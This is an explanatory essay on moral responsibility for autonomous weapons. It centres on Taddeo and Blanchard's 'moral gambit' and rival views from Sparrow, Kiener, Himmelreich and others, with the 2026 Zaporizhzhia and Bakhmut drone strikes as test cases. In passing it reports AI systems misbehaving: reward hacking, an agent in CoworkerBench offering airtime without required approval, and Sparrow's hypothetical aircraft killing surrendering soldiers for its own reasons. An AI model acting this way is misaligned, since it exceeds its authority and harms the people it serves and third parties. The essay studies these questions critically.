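# Mariarosaria Taddeo on moral responsibility for autonomous weapons and the moral gambit

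## The responsibility gap in autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapons system, once deployed, identifies, selects and attacks targets without another agent's intervention. Philosophers have argued since the 2000s over who is morally responsible for the harm such a weapon does. A soldier who shoots a prisoner is to blame, and perhaps so is the officer who gave the order. But there may be no human who can justly be blamed when a machine selects a target that nobody wanted or foresaw. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

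Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Alexander Blanchard, then at the Alan Turing Institute in London, proposed a way to close the gap in a 2022 paper in Philosophy & Technology. The work received funding from the UK's defence research programme. They argue that people who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon can take a "moral gambit" by voluntarily accepting responsibility in advance for whatever it does, knowing that it may act unpredictably. Taddeo and Blanchard think the gambit may be permissible for non-lethal autonomous weapons but not for lethal ones, however willing the person is. They conclude that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

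### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States do not agree on what these weapons are. In a companion paper, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared twelve official definitions from governments and bodies such as NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Britain's definition required a machine "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Taddeo and Blanchard thought this requirement so demanding that Britain could deny having autonomous weapons while fielding more and more of them.

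Their own definition of an autonomous weapon starts with an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal without another agent's direct intervention. An internal state is the agent's configuration at a given moment, such as the weights in a neural network, and a change of state appears as a change in behaviour. The agent becomes a weapon when people deploy it to exert physical force against an object or a living being and it can identify, select and attack the target by itself. The companion paper says "identify, select or attack", which would cover far more systems. A landmine does not qualify, because it pursues no goal and goes off when someone steps on it. A weapon that can operate without human control still qualifies when an operator supervises it.

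The definition adds that the weapon may be able to change its transition rules, the rules by which it passes from one state to the next. This is called adaptation, and it usually takes the form of learning. Of the twelve official definitions, only the French and Chinese ones stress it. Taddeo and Blanchard consider the omission serious because adaptation makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, which makes the weapon harder to control and responsibility harder to attribute. Adaptation also complicates the review of new weapons that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of states, because a weapon that keeps learning in the field differs somewhat from the one the reviewers examined.

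Much of the argument about responsibility depends on a weapon's ability to adapt, but the definition makes this ability optional, so a weapon that runs on fixed rules can still qualify as autonomous. Any unpredictability in such a weapon must come mostly from where people use it and against whom.

Taddeo and Blanchard classify autonomous weapons as lethal or non-lethal by their intended use, not their actual effect. A lethal weapon is used to kill or permanently injure people. A non-lethal one is used to incapacitate people without killing or permanently injuring them, or to destroy or disable equipment. A weapon sent to wreck a radar station believed to be empty is therefore non-lethal, even if it kills a technician inside. Taddeo and Blanchard openly accept this consequence because nobody can fully predict outcomes. But it means that the non-lethal weapons they permit include some that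 will kill.

### Sparrow's argument

Most writers on the responsibility gap test their views against a case from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and plainly want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken its target, and its orders are clear. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the killing would frighten other enemy troops. Sparrow adds in a footnote that these "reasons" might only be the result of weighing battlefield factors that the programmers told it to consider, which makes the case less like science fiction. If a human pilot had done the same, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge when the aircraft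 does it.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. On this view, killing people without anyone answering for the decision treats them "like vermin", and their relatives have a right to know who decided and why. There are also practical reasons to require responsibility. The rule that soldiers must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets does little if nobody can say who broke it, and courts cannot prosecute a crime without a culprit. Sparrow allows for accidents but objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible. As Champagne and Tonkens (2023) remark in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, nobody looks for a culprit after a tornado, but robots, unlike tornadoes, are made by people.

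Sparrow would blame the programmers if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. And the more the weapon learns from experience, the less its conduct reflects what the programmers put in, so blaming them comes to resemble blaming parents for what their grown children do.

Sparrow takes more seriously the idea that the commanding officer is responsible. The officer knew that the weapon might go astray and accepted that risk in giving the order. Armies already reason this way about long-range artillery. An officer who orders fire knows that a shell may land off target, and is held responsible for the people it kills. Sparrow grants that the analogy may be close enough if a weapon's autonomy "merely consists in the fact that its actions cannot always be reliably predicted".

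But Sparrow thinks that what sets autonomous weapons apart is that they choose their own targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice without determining it. Unpredictability cannot be the difference, because armies expect smart weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones. As the capacity to choose grows, at some point it is no longer fair to blame the officer. Sparrow does not say where that point is, and admits that the sense in which the machine "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious. One can still insist that the officer answer for everything, but this would sometimes mean holding a person "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control".

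The moral gambit revives this option. Taddeo and Blanchard deny that machines have intentions and trace the responsibility gap to unpredictability. Sparrow thought the comparison with artillery might work for this version of the problem. Taddeo and Blanchard add that the person held responsible must volunteer.

Sparrow argues that holding a machine responsible makes sense only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires a subject that can suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that, if the machine turned out to be innocent, its punishers would owe it amends. Such a machine would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever qualify. That leaves autonomous weapons in the position of child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to really control but cannot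 be held responsible for what they do.

Sparrow concedes that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the dilemma for a while. But the speed of combat and the vulnerability of communication links push armies to drop the requirement, and an operator who relies on a machine's reading of the radar has handed it part of the decision anyway. Sparrow concludes that deploying these weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

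Taddeo and Blanchard accept the premise about war, quoting Sparrow's remark about the least we owe our enemies and calling it correct. They treat meaningful moral responsibility as a precondition for any use of autonomous weapons. Such responsibility must be justified, fair, and accepted by an individual as a judgment on their own character. They disagree with Sparrow about whether anyone can meet this requirement.

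### Four conditions for fair responsibility

To show where the difficulty lies, they set out four conditions. On what they call the classic ethical approach, all four must hold at once before it is justified and fair to hold a person morally responsible for an outcome:

- **Intention.** The person meant to bring the effect about.
- **Causation.** The person's decision or action is causally connected to the effect.
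- **Understanding of consequences.** The person grasped what the effects would be, how good or bad they were, and what praise or blame would follow.
- **Choice.** The person had some freedom to choose among different courses of action.

The officer who launched Sparrow's aircraft did not meet the condition of intention, assuming the officer wanted to hit enemy forces and not men who had surrendered. The officer did not meet the condition of understanding either, having no means of knowing that the aircraft would hit such men. Nobody can weigh the moral harm of an outcome they cannot foresee.

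Causation is less clear. The bombing would not have happened without the order, and Champagne and Tonkens think activating the machine is enough of a connection. Taddeo and Blanchard list causation among the conditions that AI makes hard to meet, but their reason, which they take from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, is about intention. If Alice means to cause one thing, and that thing causes another, it does not follow that she meant to cause the second. This is true and explains why the officer did not intend the massacre, but it is no reason to doubt that the order helped cause it.

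The programmers' case is less clear. Dozens of people may each have made a decision that was harmless on its own, and only the combination caused harm. Blaming any one of them for all of the harm seems arbitrary, even if an investigator could reconstruct every step.

Taddeo and Blanchard set the choice condition aside because, in the literature they draw on, it concerns whether human beings have free will at all, and autonomous weapons don't affect that. Choice in the everyday sense, such as whether an officer could have declined to launch, does matter, and it comes up again when they ask who is able to take the moral gambit.

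### Why nobody can foresee everything the weapon will do

The failures of intention and understanding have a common root in unpredictability, and Taddeo and Blanchard find two sources of it.

One source of unpredictability is the system itself. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that learning machines might develop strategies that baffled their programmers, and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel published a rebuttal the same year. By the time Taddeo and Blanchard wrote, researchers had documented several ways this happened. In reward hacking, a system does well on the objective its designers wrote down without achieving what they wanted. A system may also meet situations its designers did not have in mind, such as a new kind of terrain, and pursue the same objective to a bad result. Sparrow's aircraft would fit the description if its designers had programmed it to consider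 the burden of holding prisoners and had given too little weight to the rule against killing them. Research on image recognition in the 2010s showed that changes to a picture too slight for a person to see could lead a neural network to misclassify it with high confidence, and there were far too many possible changes to test them all. Simpler systems, such as decision trees, are easier to predict.

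The other source is the place where the system is used. Arthur Holland Michel, in a 2020 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), described a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is highly reliable and its engineers know exactly how it responds to any given obstacle, the people who send it in cannot predict what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. An autonomous weapon also faces an enemy, who has good reason to act unpredictably.

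Taddeo and Blanchard call listing everything a system might do in a given setting intractable, though not logically impossible. The features of the system, the surroundings, the operator's grasp of the technology and the opponent's behaviour all vary and interact, producing too many combinations for anyone to work through. The difficulty is a matter of degree, since a weapon is much more predictable in a closed, well-surveyed area than in a city. UNIDIR, presenting a later report by Holland Michel, called the resulting failures "known unknowns", meaning that people can be sure some will occur without being able to say which.

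AI has changed a great deal since 2022, and the newer evidence on its predictability is mixed and comes from office and computer work rather than weapons. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents through simulated working days among simulated colleagues, three times per task. The best agent, Astra 6.2, solved 84.0 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 50.0 per cent every time. In one task it played a television programming director. It passed every check on one run, but on the other two it offered an advertiser airtime without the required approval. Results were steadier on more solitary work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an earlier Astra model attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It got full marks in every run on 40 tasks and in no run on five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released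 between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A battlefield seems closer to the simulated office than to solitary computer work, because it is full of people with their own purposes. Even if a system were perfectly consistent on a repeated task, its operators would still not know what is in the tunnels.

The unpredictable behaviour Taddeo and Blanchard have in mind follows correctly from how the system works and the conditions it operates in, but nobody could have anticipated it. It differs from malfunction because nothing has broken, and nobody need have been careless. When a missile's guidance fails because a manufacturer skipped a test, by contrast, someone could and should have prevented the failure, and negligence is the right charge.

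It is open to dispute whether many real cases would look like this. Rao, in *Why the Responsibility Gap is Not a Compelling Objection*, an Oxford student essay of 2023, argues that developers can be blameworthy without predicting exactly how a weapon will fail. If vision systems are known to mistake civilians for soldiers, and the developers did not rule that out with enough confidence before selling the weapon, they are negligent even though the particular mistake surprised them. This seems right, and it means that many supposed gaps are cases of ordinary carelessness. Rao concedes that some accidents would remain after sensible testing, but compares them to a gun misfiring and expects them to be rare. Sparrow objected to weapons for which such cases are typical, so the two disagree partly about how common they would be, and neither gives a figure. The problem remains for an officer who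 has done all the careful testing and still knows that the weapon may do something nobody thought to test for.

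## Accepting responsibility in advance

An officer who has tested a weapon with all due care and still cannot foresee its behavior does not meet the four conditions for fair blame. Taddeo and Blanchard consider and reject four other possible ways of assigning responsibility before offering their own.

### Other ways of assigning responsibility

One proposal is to blame the organisations that design and build lethal autonomous weapons. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible as an agent in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh the options, and controls which one it takes. Taylor applied this argument to these organisations in a 2020 paper. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that workers on strike may share an intention, but the people who make an AI system do different jobs in different places and may not understand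 the project as a whole. Blaming the group would therefore place guilt on people who never shared its intention.

This is not quite fair to List and Pettit, since one can hold a defence ministry responsible without holding every clerk in it responsible. But then no individual answers for the harm, and Taddeo and Blanchard follow the Nuremberg tribunal in insisting that crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities". The organisation, like its employees, also did not intend the weapon's unexpected behaviour.

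Miller (2025), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, argues for a version of collective responsibility that does apply to individuals. Each person in a joint action is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the result. In one example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies the video, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. All of them are morally responsible for the man's death, even if army rules name only the commander. But their action is joint because they share an end. When a weapon does something nobody wanted, there is no shared end, so Miller has to rely on what the people involved knew.

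Responsibility could instead attach to a high office, as when a minister answers for a department's failures without having caused them. Taddeo and Blanchard see the democratic appeal of this, but object that it assigns responsibility by post rather than by what people intended, decided or did, which makes the responsibility nominal and risks creating scapegoats.

Armies already divide responsibility by rank, on two assumptions. The first is that commanders know more and decide more, so they should answer for more. The second is that soldiers under orders have less freedom, so some of the responsibility for their acts passes to their superiors. Taddeo and Blanchard doubt that either assumption holds for autonomous weapons. A general may understand a campaign broadly but know little about how a particular drone behaves in a particular place, while a technician on the spot knows a good deal.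 Reports lose detail as they pass up the ranks, and will probably lose more once armies use these weapons routinely and in large numbers. Taddeo and Blanchard admit that this is a practical problem, which an army could fix.

Their other objection concerns control. Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over them, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that the doctrine does not fit autonomous weapons, because no officer can prevent what nobody can foresee. They seem to be right, but the doctrine is about failing to stop somebody else. An officer who launches a weapon has acted, and may be responsible for the launch even if the weapon is nothing like a disobedient soldier.

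Luciano Floridi's proposal assigns responsibility without requiring fault. If many harmless decisions combine to cause harm, everyone who contributed is fully responsible, however careful they were and whatever they intended. Floridi wants to give everyone in the network a reason to take more care, not to punish them. Taddeo and Blanchard value that incentive, but it can be very hard to establish who contributed what when a system is opaque or a state is secretive. Their main objection is that responsibility without blame or praise leaves the responsibility gap open, because they regard blame as part of righting a wrong.

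### Whether commanders are responsible anyway

The argument for a gap assumes that commanders lack the control that responsibility requires. Himmelreich (2019) denies this in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, using a strict definition of control. Under this definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in every relevantly similar situation and it would not occur in any of them without that order.

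Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular truck. The commander did not control the bombing of that truck, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led the drone to bomb something else, or nothing. But the commander did control whether there was an armed drone in the region that might bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and thinks that controlling it is enough for moral responsibility.

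To support this, Himmelreich imagines a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Because the killer wants a death, whereas the commander does not want a massacre, Himmelreich adds a second case. A mountain rescue commander knowingly sends rangers into danger to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander may have done nothing wrong but still has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise.

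As for foresight, Himmelreich thinks any commander knows that mistakes happen. Taddeo and Blanchard would agree, but they think fair blame requires an understanding of the particular harm. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because Himmelreich concludes that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, not for the bombing as such, and leaves open when the commander is also to blame.

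Miller goes further, arguing that politicians and commanders who deployed a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible if unjust harm results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. On this view, there is arguably no moral gap, only gaps in law and regulation.

Neither view requires people to volunteer for responsibility in order to have it. If either is right, people who knowingly deploy an unpredictable weapon are responsible even if they decline the gambit, so the gambit has to add something to the responsibility they already bear.

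### The terms of the gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard want more than answerability for a risk. They define meaningful moral responsibility by three criteria. It is justified if the person acted intentionally and their decisions helped cause the outcome. It is fair if the person had enough information and understanding of the situation to consider the alternatives. The person must also accept it as an individual, not on behalf of their army or firm.

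The gambit is their way of meeting this standard with a weapon nobody can fully predict. Taddeo (2024) returned to it in chapter 7 of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, under almost the same title as the 2022 paper. In the paper, it works like this:

1. The people involved learn how the weapon works, where it will operate and what could go wrong. They understand that no amount of care will let them predict everything it may do.
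2. They and their institution do all they can to limit the harm that unpredicted behaviour might cause.
3. Each person decides whether to go ahead. Those who do accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon may do in that operation, foreseen or not, while hoping that nothing unwanted happens.
4. If something unwanted does happen, they take the blame personally.

The gambit is an acceptance of responsibility for what the weapon does, separate from agreeing to join an operation whose outcome is uncertain. Everyone who intentionally takes part in designing, developing or using the weapon takes the gambit, but those who decide on its deployment take it only if they have a choice about using it. Nobody can order a person to accept, and acceptance cannot come with a job, because either would assign responsibility from outside, which is what made the other proposals nominal.

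These terms suit an officer better than an engineer. An officer can accept responsibility for one operation, knowing something about the place and the enemy. An engineer may finish work years before anyone plans the operation, and would have to accept responsibility for uses they know nothing about. Taddeo and Blanchard also don't say what should happen if one developer out of a hundred refuses.

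### Whether a subordinate can take it

An operator who receives an order to launch usually cannot refuse without risking punishment. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Taddeo and Blanchard quote, describes soldiers under orders as men "whose acts are not entirely their own". An operator in that position has not taken the moral gambit, even though they may have signed a form accepting responsibility.

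The officer who could have decided against launching is the obvious person to accept responsibility, but may not know enough about the weapon's risks. On Taddeo and Blanchard's account of the chain of command, junior people close to the weapon may understand those risks best, and they may have no choice about launching it.

An army could reduce the problem by briefing the deciding officer in detail. It could also let operators decline without penalty, as it might ask for volunteers for an unusually dangerous mission. Operators would need to keep that freedom under the pressures of war. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) describes growing fears, sharpened by competition with China, that hesitation will become a strategic liability. An operator who wants more time to think about the gambit would be hesitating in this sense. Filler worries most that commanders will use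 the machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgment, and an acceptance form that everyone signs as routine would do nothing to stop them.

Operators who obey an order are still responsible for carrying it out. As Miller notes, a superior's authority does not necessarily cancel a subordinate's responsibility. But this responsibility is different from having volunteered to answer for whatever follows.

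### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens had already proposed in 2015 that a person could accept blame in advance for what autonomous robots do. They called this blank check responsibility, and in 2023 they extended it from war to robots in general. As in the moral gambit, the person knows that the machine may do harm and agrees beforehand to take the blame for harm nobody could have predicted, but the two proposals differ in other ways.

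| | Blank check, 2015 | Blank check, 2023 | Moral gambit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts | A person of high military or political standing | The person who activates the robot | Everyone who intentionally takes part in design, development or use |
| What for | The actions of all autonomous robots | Whatever the robot does once active | Whatever the weapon does in a specific operation |
| Link to the harm | None needed beyond the agreement | Switching the robot on | A part in making or using the weapon |
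| Can it come with a post? | Yes, as a condition of holding it | Yes, if the duties are clear and the person freely takes the job | No |

Taddeo and Blanchard dismiss the 2015 version as nominal because it identifies the responsible person by rank. The 2023 version meets much of this objection, since the person who vouches for the robot also switches it on. Champagne and Tonkens adopt their critics' term, remarking that nothing in their own account compels anyone to accept this "moral gambit", as one can always leave the robot off. They also answer the charge directly, suggesting that social practices can change, so people may come to find vouching for robots natural. This answer is weaker, because people can also get used to an unfair practice.

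The largest remaining differences are that Champagne and Tonkens let responsibility come with a job and do not rule out lethal weapons.

### What acceptance can and cannot do

Taddeo and Blanchard write that it would be "unjustified and unfair" to ask people to take meaningful responsibility for everything an unpredictable weapon might do. Yet they think people can close the responsibility gap by accepting this responsibility voluntarily, so their argument depends on what that acceptance changes.

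Suppose an officer sends a drone to disable enemy radar trucks and it destroys a hospital's generator instead. The officer had prepared properly and had accepted responsibility the evening before. Accepting responsibility did not make the officer intend or foresee the strike on the generator. The officer knew that something might go wrong, but already knew this before accepting. So for the officer to be morally responsible, acceptance has to take the place of the missing intention and foresight.

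This is hard to reconcile with Taddeo and Blanchard's statement that responsibility is justified and fair only when all four conditions hold. They could apply the conditions to the decision to use the weapon, since the officer meant to use it, caused its use, understood the risk and could have declined. But then the officer would be responsible for taking the risk, much as Himmelreich argued, even without having accepted responsibility in advance.

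Alternatively, they could argue that consent changes what is fair. Champagne and Tonkens mention parents who vouch for a grown child's mortgage. If the child stops paying, the bank can fairly demand the money from the parents, who neither intended nor foresaw the default. Consent works here because one person can take over another's debt. It is less clear that a person can take on blame this way, particularly if the blame is meant as a judgment of their character.

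Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, argues that people cannot make themselves blameworthy by agreeing in advance to be blamed. To blame people is to find fault with them, and people are at fault when they do something harmful or wrong, or fail to do something required of them, without justification or excuse. If a commander was not at fault, blame is not fitting even if the commander agreed to it, just as it is not fitting to hate people merely because they declare themselves worthy of hate. If the commander was at fault, blame is already fitting and the agreement adds nothing. Kiener thinks this holds whether blame is a judgment, an emotion such as resentment, or a change in a relationship. He thinks it also holds for criminal punishment, which expresses blame.

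The law does convict some people without proof of fault, under strict liability. Kiener replies that these are mostly minor offences with little stigma, and that the burden normally falls on those who gain most from the dangerous activity. Killing surrendering soldiers is not a minor offence, and commanders are not the ones who gain most from the weapons. Letting commanders accept liability when they take up their post helps only a little, because they do not know what harm they will be liable for. Letting them accept or decline later, while in post, would be fairer, but then perhaps nobody would accept and the responsibility gap would remain. Taddeo and Blanchard answer this last point by making responsibility a precondition of using the weapon, so if nobody accepts it, the weapon stays unused.

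The dilemma about fault is harder for Taddeo and Blanchard. Kiener raised it against the blank check and did not discuss the gambit, but it applies to the gambit too, since Taddeo and Blanchard's account still includes blame. In one way it applies with more force, because the gambit requires every possible precaution, so people who take it properly are not at fault. An officer who skimped on precautions would deserve blame even without the gambit. Taddeo and Blanchard also cannot say that taking the gamble was itself the fault. They hold that it may be permissible with non-lethal weapons, and someone who takes a permissible risk with due care has a justification.

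They could appeal to moral luck, the idea, accepted by some philosophers, that people can be responsible for results beyond their control. On that view the officer might be to blame for the generator, but again this would be true whether or not the officer had accepted responsibility in advance.

Champagne and Tonkens answered Kiener in 2023. They argue that indirect fault is enough if the person freely accepted it, especially when no other kind of fault can be found. If nobody had vouched for the robot, nobody would have switched it on and there would have been no harm.

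That establishes a connection to the harm, but not fault. Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault, even though the child would have lived if the driver had stayed at home. Champagne and Tonkens add that people who activate a robot know it might cause harm, so they could be accused of negligence or of taking undue risk. Sometimes that accusation is right, but these are ordinary faults, and people can be blamed for them without having accepted responsibility in advance.

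Their argument from deterrence is better. An officer who expects to take the blame will want to test the weapon for longer, or may not use it at all. This could give an army good reason to adopt the practice, even if the officer does not strictly deserve the blame.

### Accepting answerability without blame

Kiener proposes that people take on answerability instead. They would owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps also an apology and steps to prevent a repetition, without being liable to blame or punishment. Kiener compares this to making a promise, which gives the other person a claim they can insist on or waive. Someone who takes on answerability gives victims a similar claim, so they do not have to treat the harm as a natural misfortune or a matter for insurers.

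Only people involved in developing or using the system can accept responsibility in this way, because a stranger's apology would mean little and might be insulting. They can do so before or after the harm. Champagne and Tonkens object to accepting responsibility afterwards, partly because it comes too late to deter anyone. But Kiener thinks employers could make answerability a condition of certain jobs, since having to explain oneself is a lighter burden than blame. That would make it more likely that someone steps forward.

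This would partly meet Sparrow's demand that relatives learn who decided on a killing and why. It would not satisfy Taddeo and Blanchard, who rejected Floridi's proposal because it involved no blame and who do not accept that holding a job is enough to make someone responsible. Still, the promise to answer to the people a weapon harms is the part of the gambit that best withstands the dilemma, because a person can owe an explanation without having been at fault.

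A promise may not even be necessary. Kiener (2024) no longer thinks the problem is best described as a gap, and treats the lorry driver as a prime example of someone who is morally answerable without fault. If the driver owes the child's family an answer without having agreed to give one, the officer presumably owes one to the people at the hospital. Accepting responsibility in advance would then be useful mainly for making the duty explicit and letting victims know whom to ask.

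## Lethal weapons and human control

Taddeo and Blanchard argue that the moral gambit is impermissible with lethal autonomous weapons because it risks the lives of people who have not volunteered for it. An officer may be willing to take the blame for whatever a weapon does, but in their view this does not make it permissible to launch a lethal weapon whose behaviour the officer cannot predict. They defend this position separately for civilians and for soldiers.

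### The argument against lethal use

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objects, so civilians are immune at all times. A weapon that is unpredictable in how it identifies, selects and engages human targets may attack a civilian. Taddeo and Blanchard conclude that using such a weapon violates the principle, even if its users hope it will attack only legitimate targets.

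Soldiers are a harder case, because many philosophers think that soldiers give up their right not to be killed when they fight. If so, it seems to make no difference whether a person or a machine kills them. Taddeo and Blanchard accept the premise for the sake of argument, but reply that some ways of killing a soldier are still wrong. They argue that soldiers give up the right on the understanding that the enemy will respect military necessity and the moral equality of combatants.

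Military necessity allows an army only the force it needs for a legitimate military purpose. Taddeo and Blanchard can imagine a lethal autonomous weapon passing this test in what Walzer calls a supreme emergency, when a community faces destruction and may use any means to survive. They think this implausible in practice, partly because such emergencies are rare. But this standard is oddly strict, since armies attack enemy soldiers every day to gain ground or protect their own troops, and necessity normally allows it even when no nation's survival is at stake. Walzer meant supreme emergency as an exception to the rules of war, above all to the immunity of civilians. His main example was Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. If the exception is sound, it is hard to see why it would loosen only the rules that protect soldiers.

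The argument depends more on moral equality, the principle that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties, whichever side's cause is just. Taddeo and Blanchard borrow from the philosophers Michael Skerker, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, who in 2020 described a kind of martial contract between enemies. Under it, soldiers give up their claim not to be attacked, but only in relation to enemies who follow norms that balance military advantage against suffering. One of those norms forbids killing in a wanton or cavalier way. Taddeo and Blanchard infer that soldiers accept being killed only by an intentional act, and not as the result of "a lost moral gambit".

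This inference goes too far. Stray shells kill soldiers too, and few people think the gunners have betrayed them. Whether someone is cavalier about a life depends on how much care they take, and the gambit requires every possible precaution. It is also unclear what counts as an intentional killing here. Gunners who shell a trench intend to kill whoever is in it rather than any particular soldier, and an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against the same trench has the same intention. The most troubling departures from that intention would be attacks on medics, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering, and other rules already protect those people. Some philosophers, such as Jeff McMahan, also reject moral equality, because they think soldiers fighting for an unjust cause have no right to kill those who resist them.

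Taddeo and Blanchard reach a conclusion about lethal autonomous weapons close to Sparrow's view that using them is always unfair to someone. An officer who volunteers to take responsibility has little reason to complain of unfairness, but the gambit doesn't make the use of these weapons any fairer to the people killed.

Taddeo and Blanchard also conclude that nobody can bear meaningful moral responsibility for what lethal autonomous weapons do, but this doesn't follow. If launching such a weapon is wrong, an officer who knowingly launches it is at fault, at least for the launch. Kiener's objection that people cannot deserve blame without fault therefore doesn't apply to this officer. So if the ban is justified, it is easier to find someone to blame for a lethal weapon than for a non-lethal one that an officer used properly.

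### How an autonomous weapon differs from artillery

Gunners cannot be sure whom a shell will hit, yet Taddeo and Blanchard don't say that using artillery is always wrong, and the law doesn't always forbid it. The law forbids attacking civilians and using weapons that an army cannot direct at a military target or whose effects it cannot limit. But it permits attacks that may unintentionally kill civilians, provided the expected deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage.

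The best reason to treat autonomous weapons differently is that they make a different kind of error. A shell lands near the point the gunners aimed at, and they know from testing how widely shells scatter, so they can hold their fire if the area includes a school. An autonomous weapon can also misidentify its target. It might classify a tractor as a tank anywhere within its range, and a hundred copies running the same software might all make the same error.

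But this is a difference of degree. Taddeo and Blanchard note that restricting a weapon's range or payload can limit its unpredictability. A lethal weapon that can operate for only ten minutes, over a stretch of front line with no civilians, might endanger bystanders less than a barrage would. In a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) mentions experts who think weapons should in future be required to have AI. They argue that bombs and shells cannot detect what they will hit, whereas an AI system can at least make a decision before striking. How much that helps depends on how well the system recognises what its sensors detect.

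The principle of distinction is therefore a strong reason not to use lethal weapons whose effects nobody can limit, but a weaker reason to rule out all lethal autonomous weapons.

### Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut

Two recent cases test Taddeo and Blanchard's distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flying towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. According to the Ukrainian officials and experts whom Kramer interviewed, operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once there, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

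Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, gives investigators' reasons for thinking no pilot was involved. The drone had no antenna for contact with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. It carried a small commercial Nvidia computer, which held images of the terrain for navigation and code that showed what kinds of targets the drone would attack. The evidence comes from one side in the war, although reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the photographs were its own.

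Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow points out that people had decided to launch it, chosen the petrol station and chosen gas cylinders as the target. The drone only had to home in on them, and weapons have long been able to do that sort of thing. The Israeli Harpy, for instance, flies around until someone switches on an air defence radar and then crashes into it. It seemed new to Sparrow that Russia had used such a weapon, that it ran on a widely available chip and that it had killed civilians.

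Under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, the drone probably counts as autonomous. It found its way by camera, nobody intervened after launch, and it could identify, select and attack a tank by itself. It is not reported to have learned anything in flight, but their definition does not require that. The doubt is over whether the target was the petrol station, which people selected, or the tank, which the drone was to select. It seems better to treat the tank as the target, because people always give an autonomous weapon some instructions about where to go and what to attack. If such instructions made a weapon non-autonomous, hardly any autonomous weapons would exist.

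If the purpose was to destroy fuel tanks, the drone was also a non-lethal weapon by their definition, and so belongs to the class for which they may allow the gambit. But Kramer reports that it is unclear why the Russians chose such targets for their tests, and someone who blows up propane tanks in a city may well want to kill people. Outsiders have to guess what the attackers intended, which makes purpose an awkward basis for deciding which weapons are permissible.

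Taddeo and Blanchard would not approve of the attack, but their reasons don't depend on whether it is classified as lethal or non-lethal. They allow non-lethal use only if the people in charge have reduced the risk of death as far as possible, and the principle of distinction protects civilian property as well as civilians. If the worry is about gambling with lives, what matters is how likely a launch is to kill people who are not legitimate targets. A weapon aimed at equipment in a city may be more likely to kill such people than one aimed at soldiers in an empty field.

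A reported Ukrainian test comes close to being that second weapon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that they struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker, told New Scientist, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The evidence is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia because the story comes from Ukraine's own defence industry.

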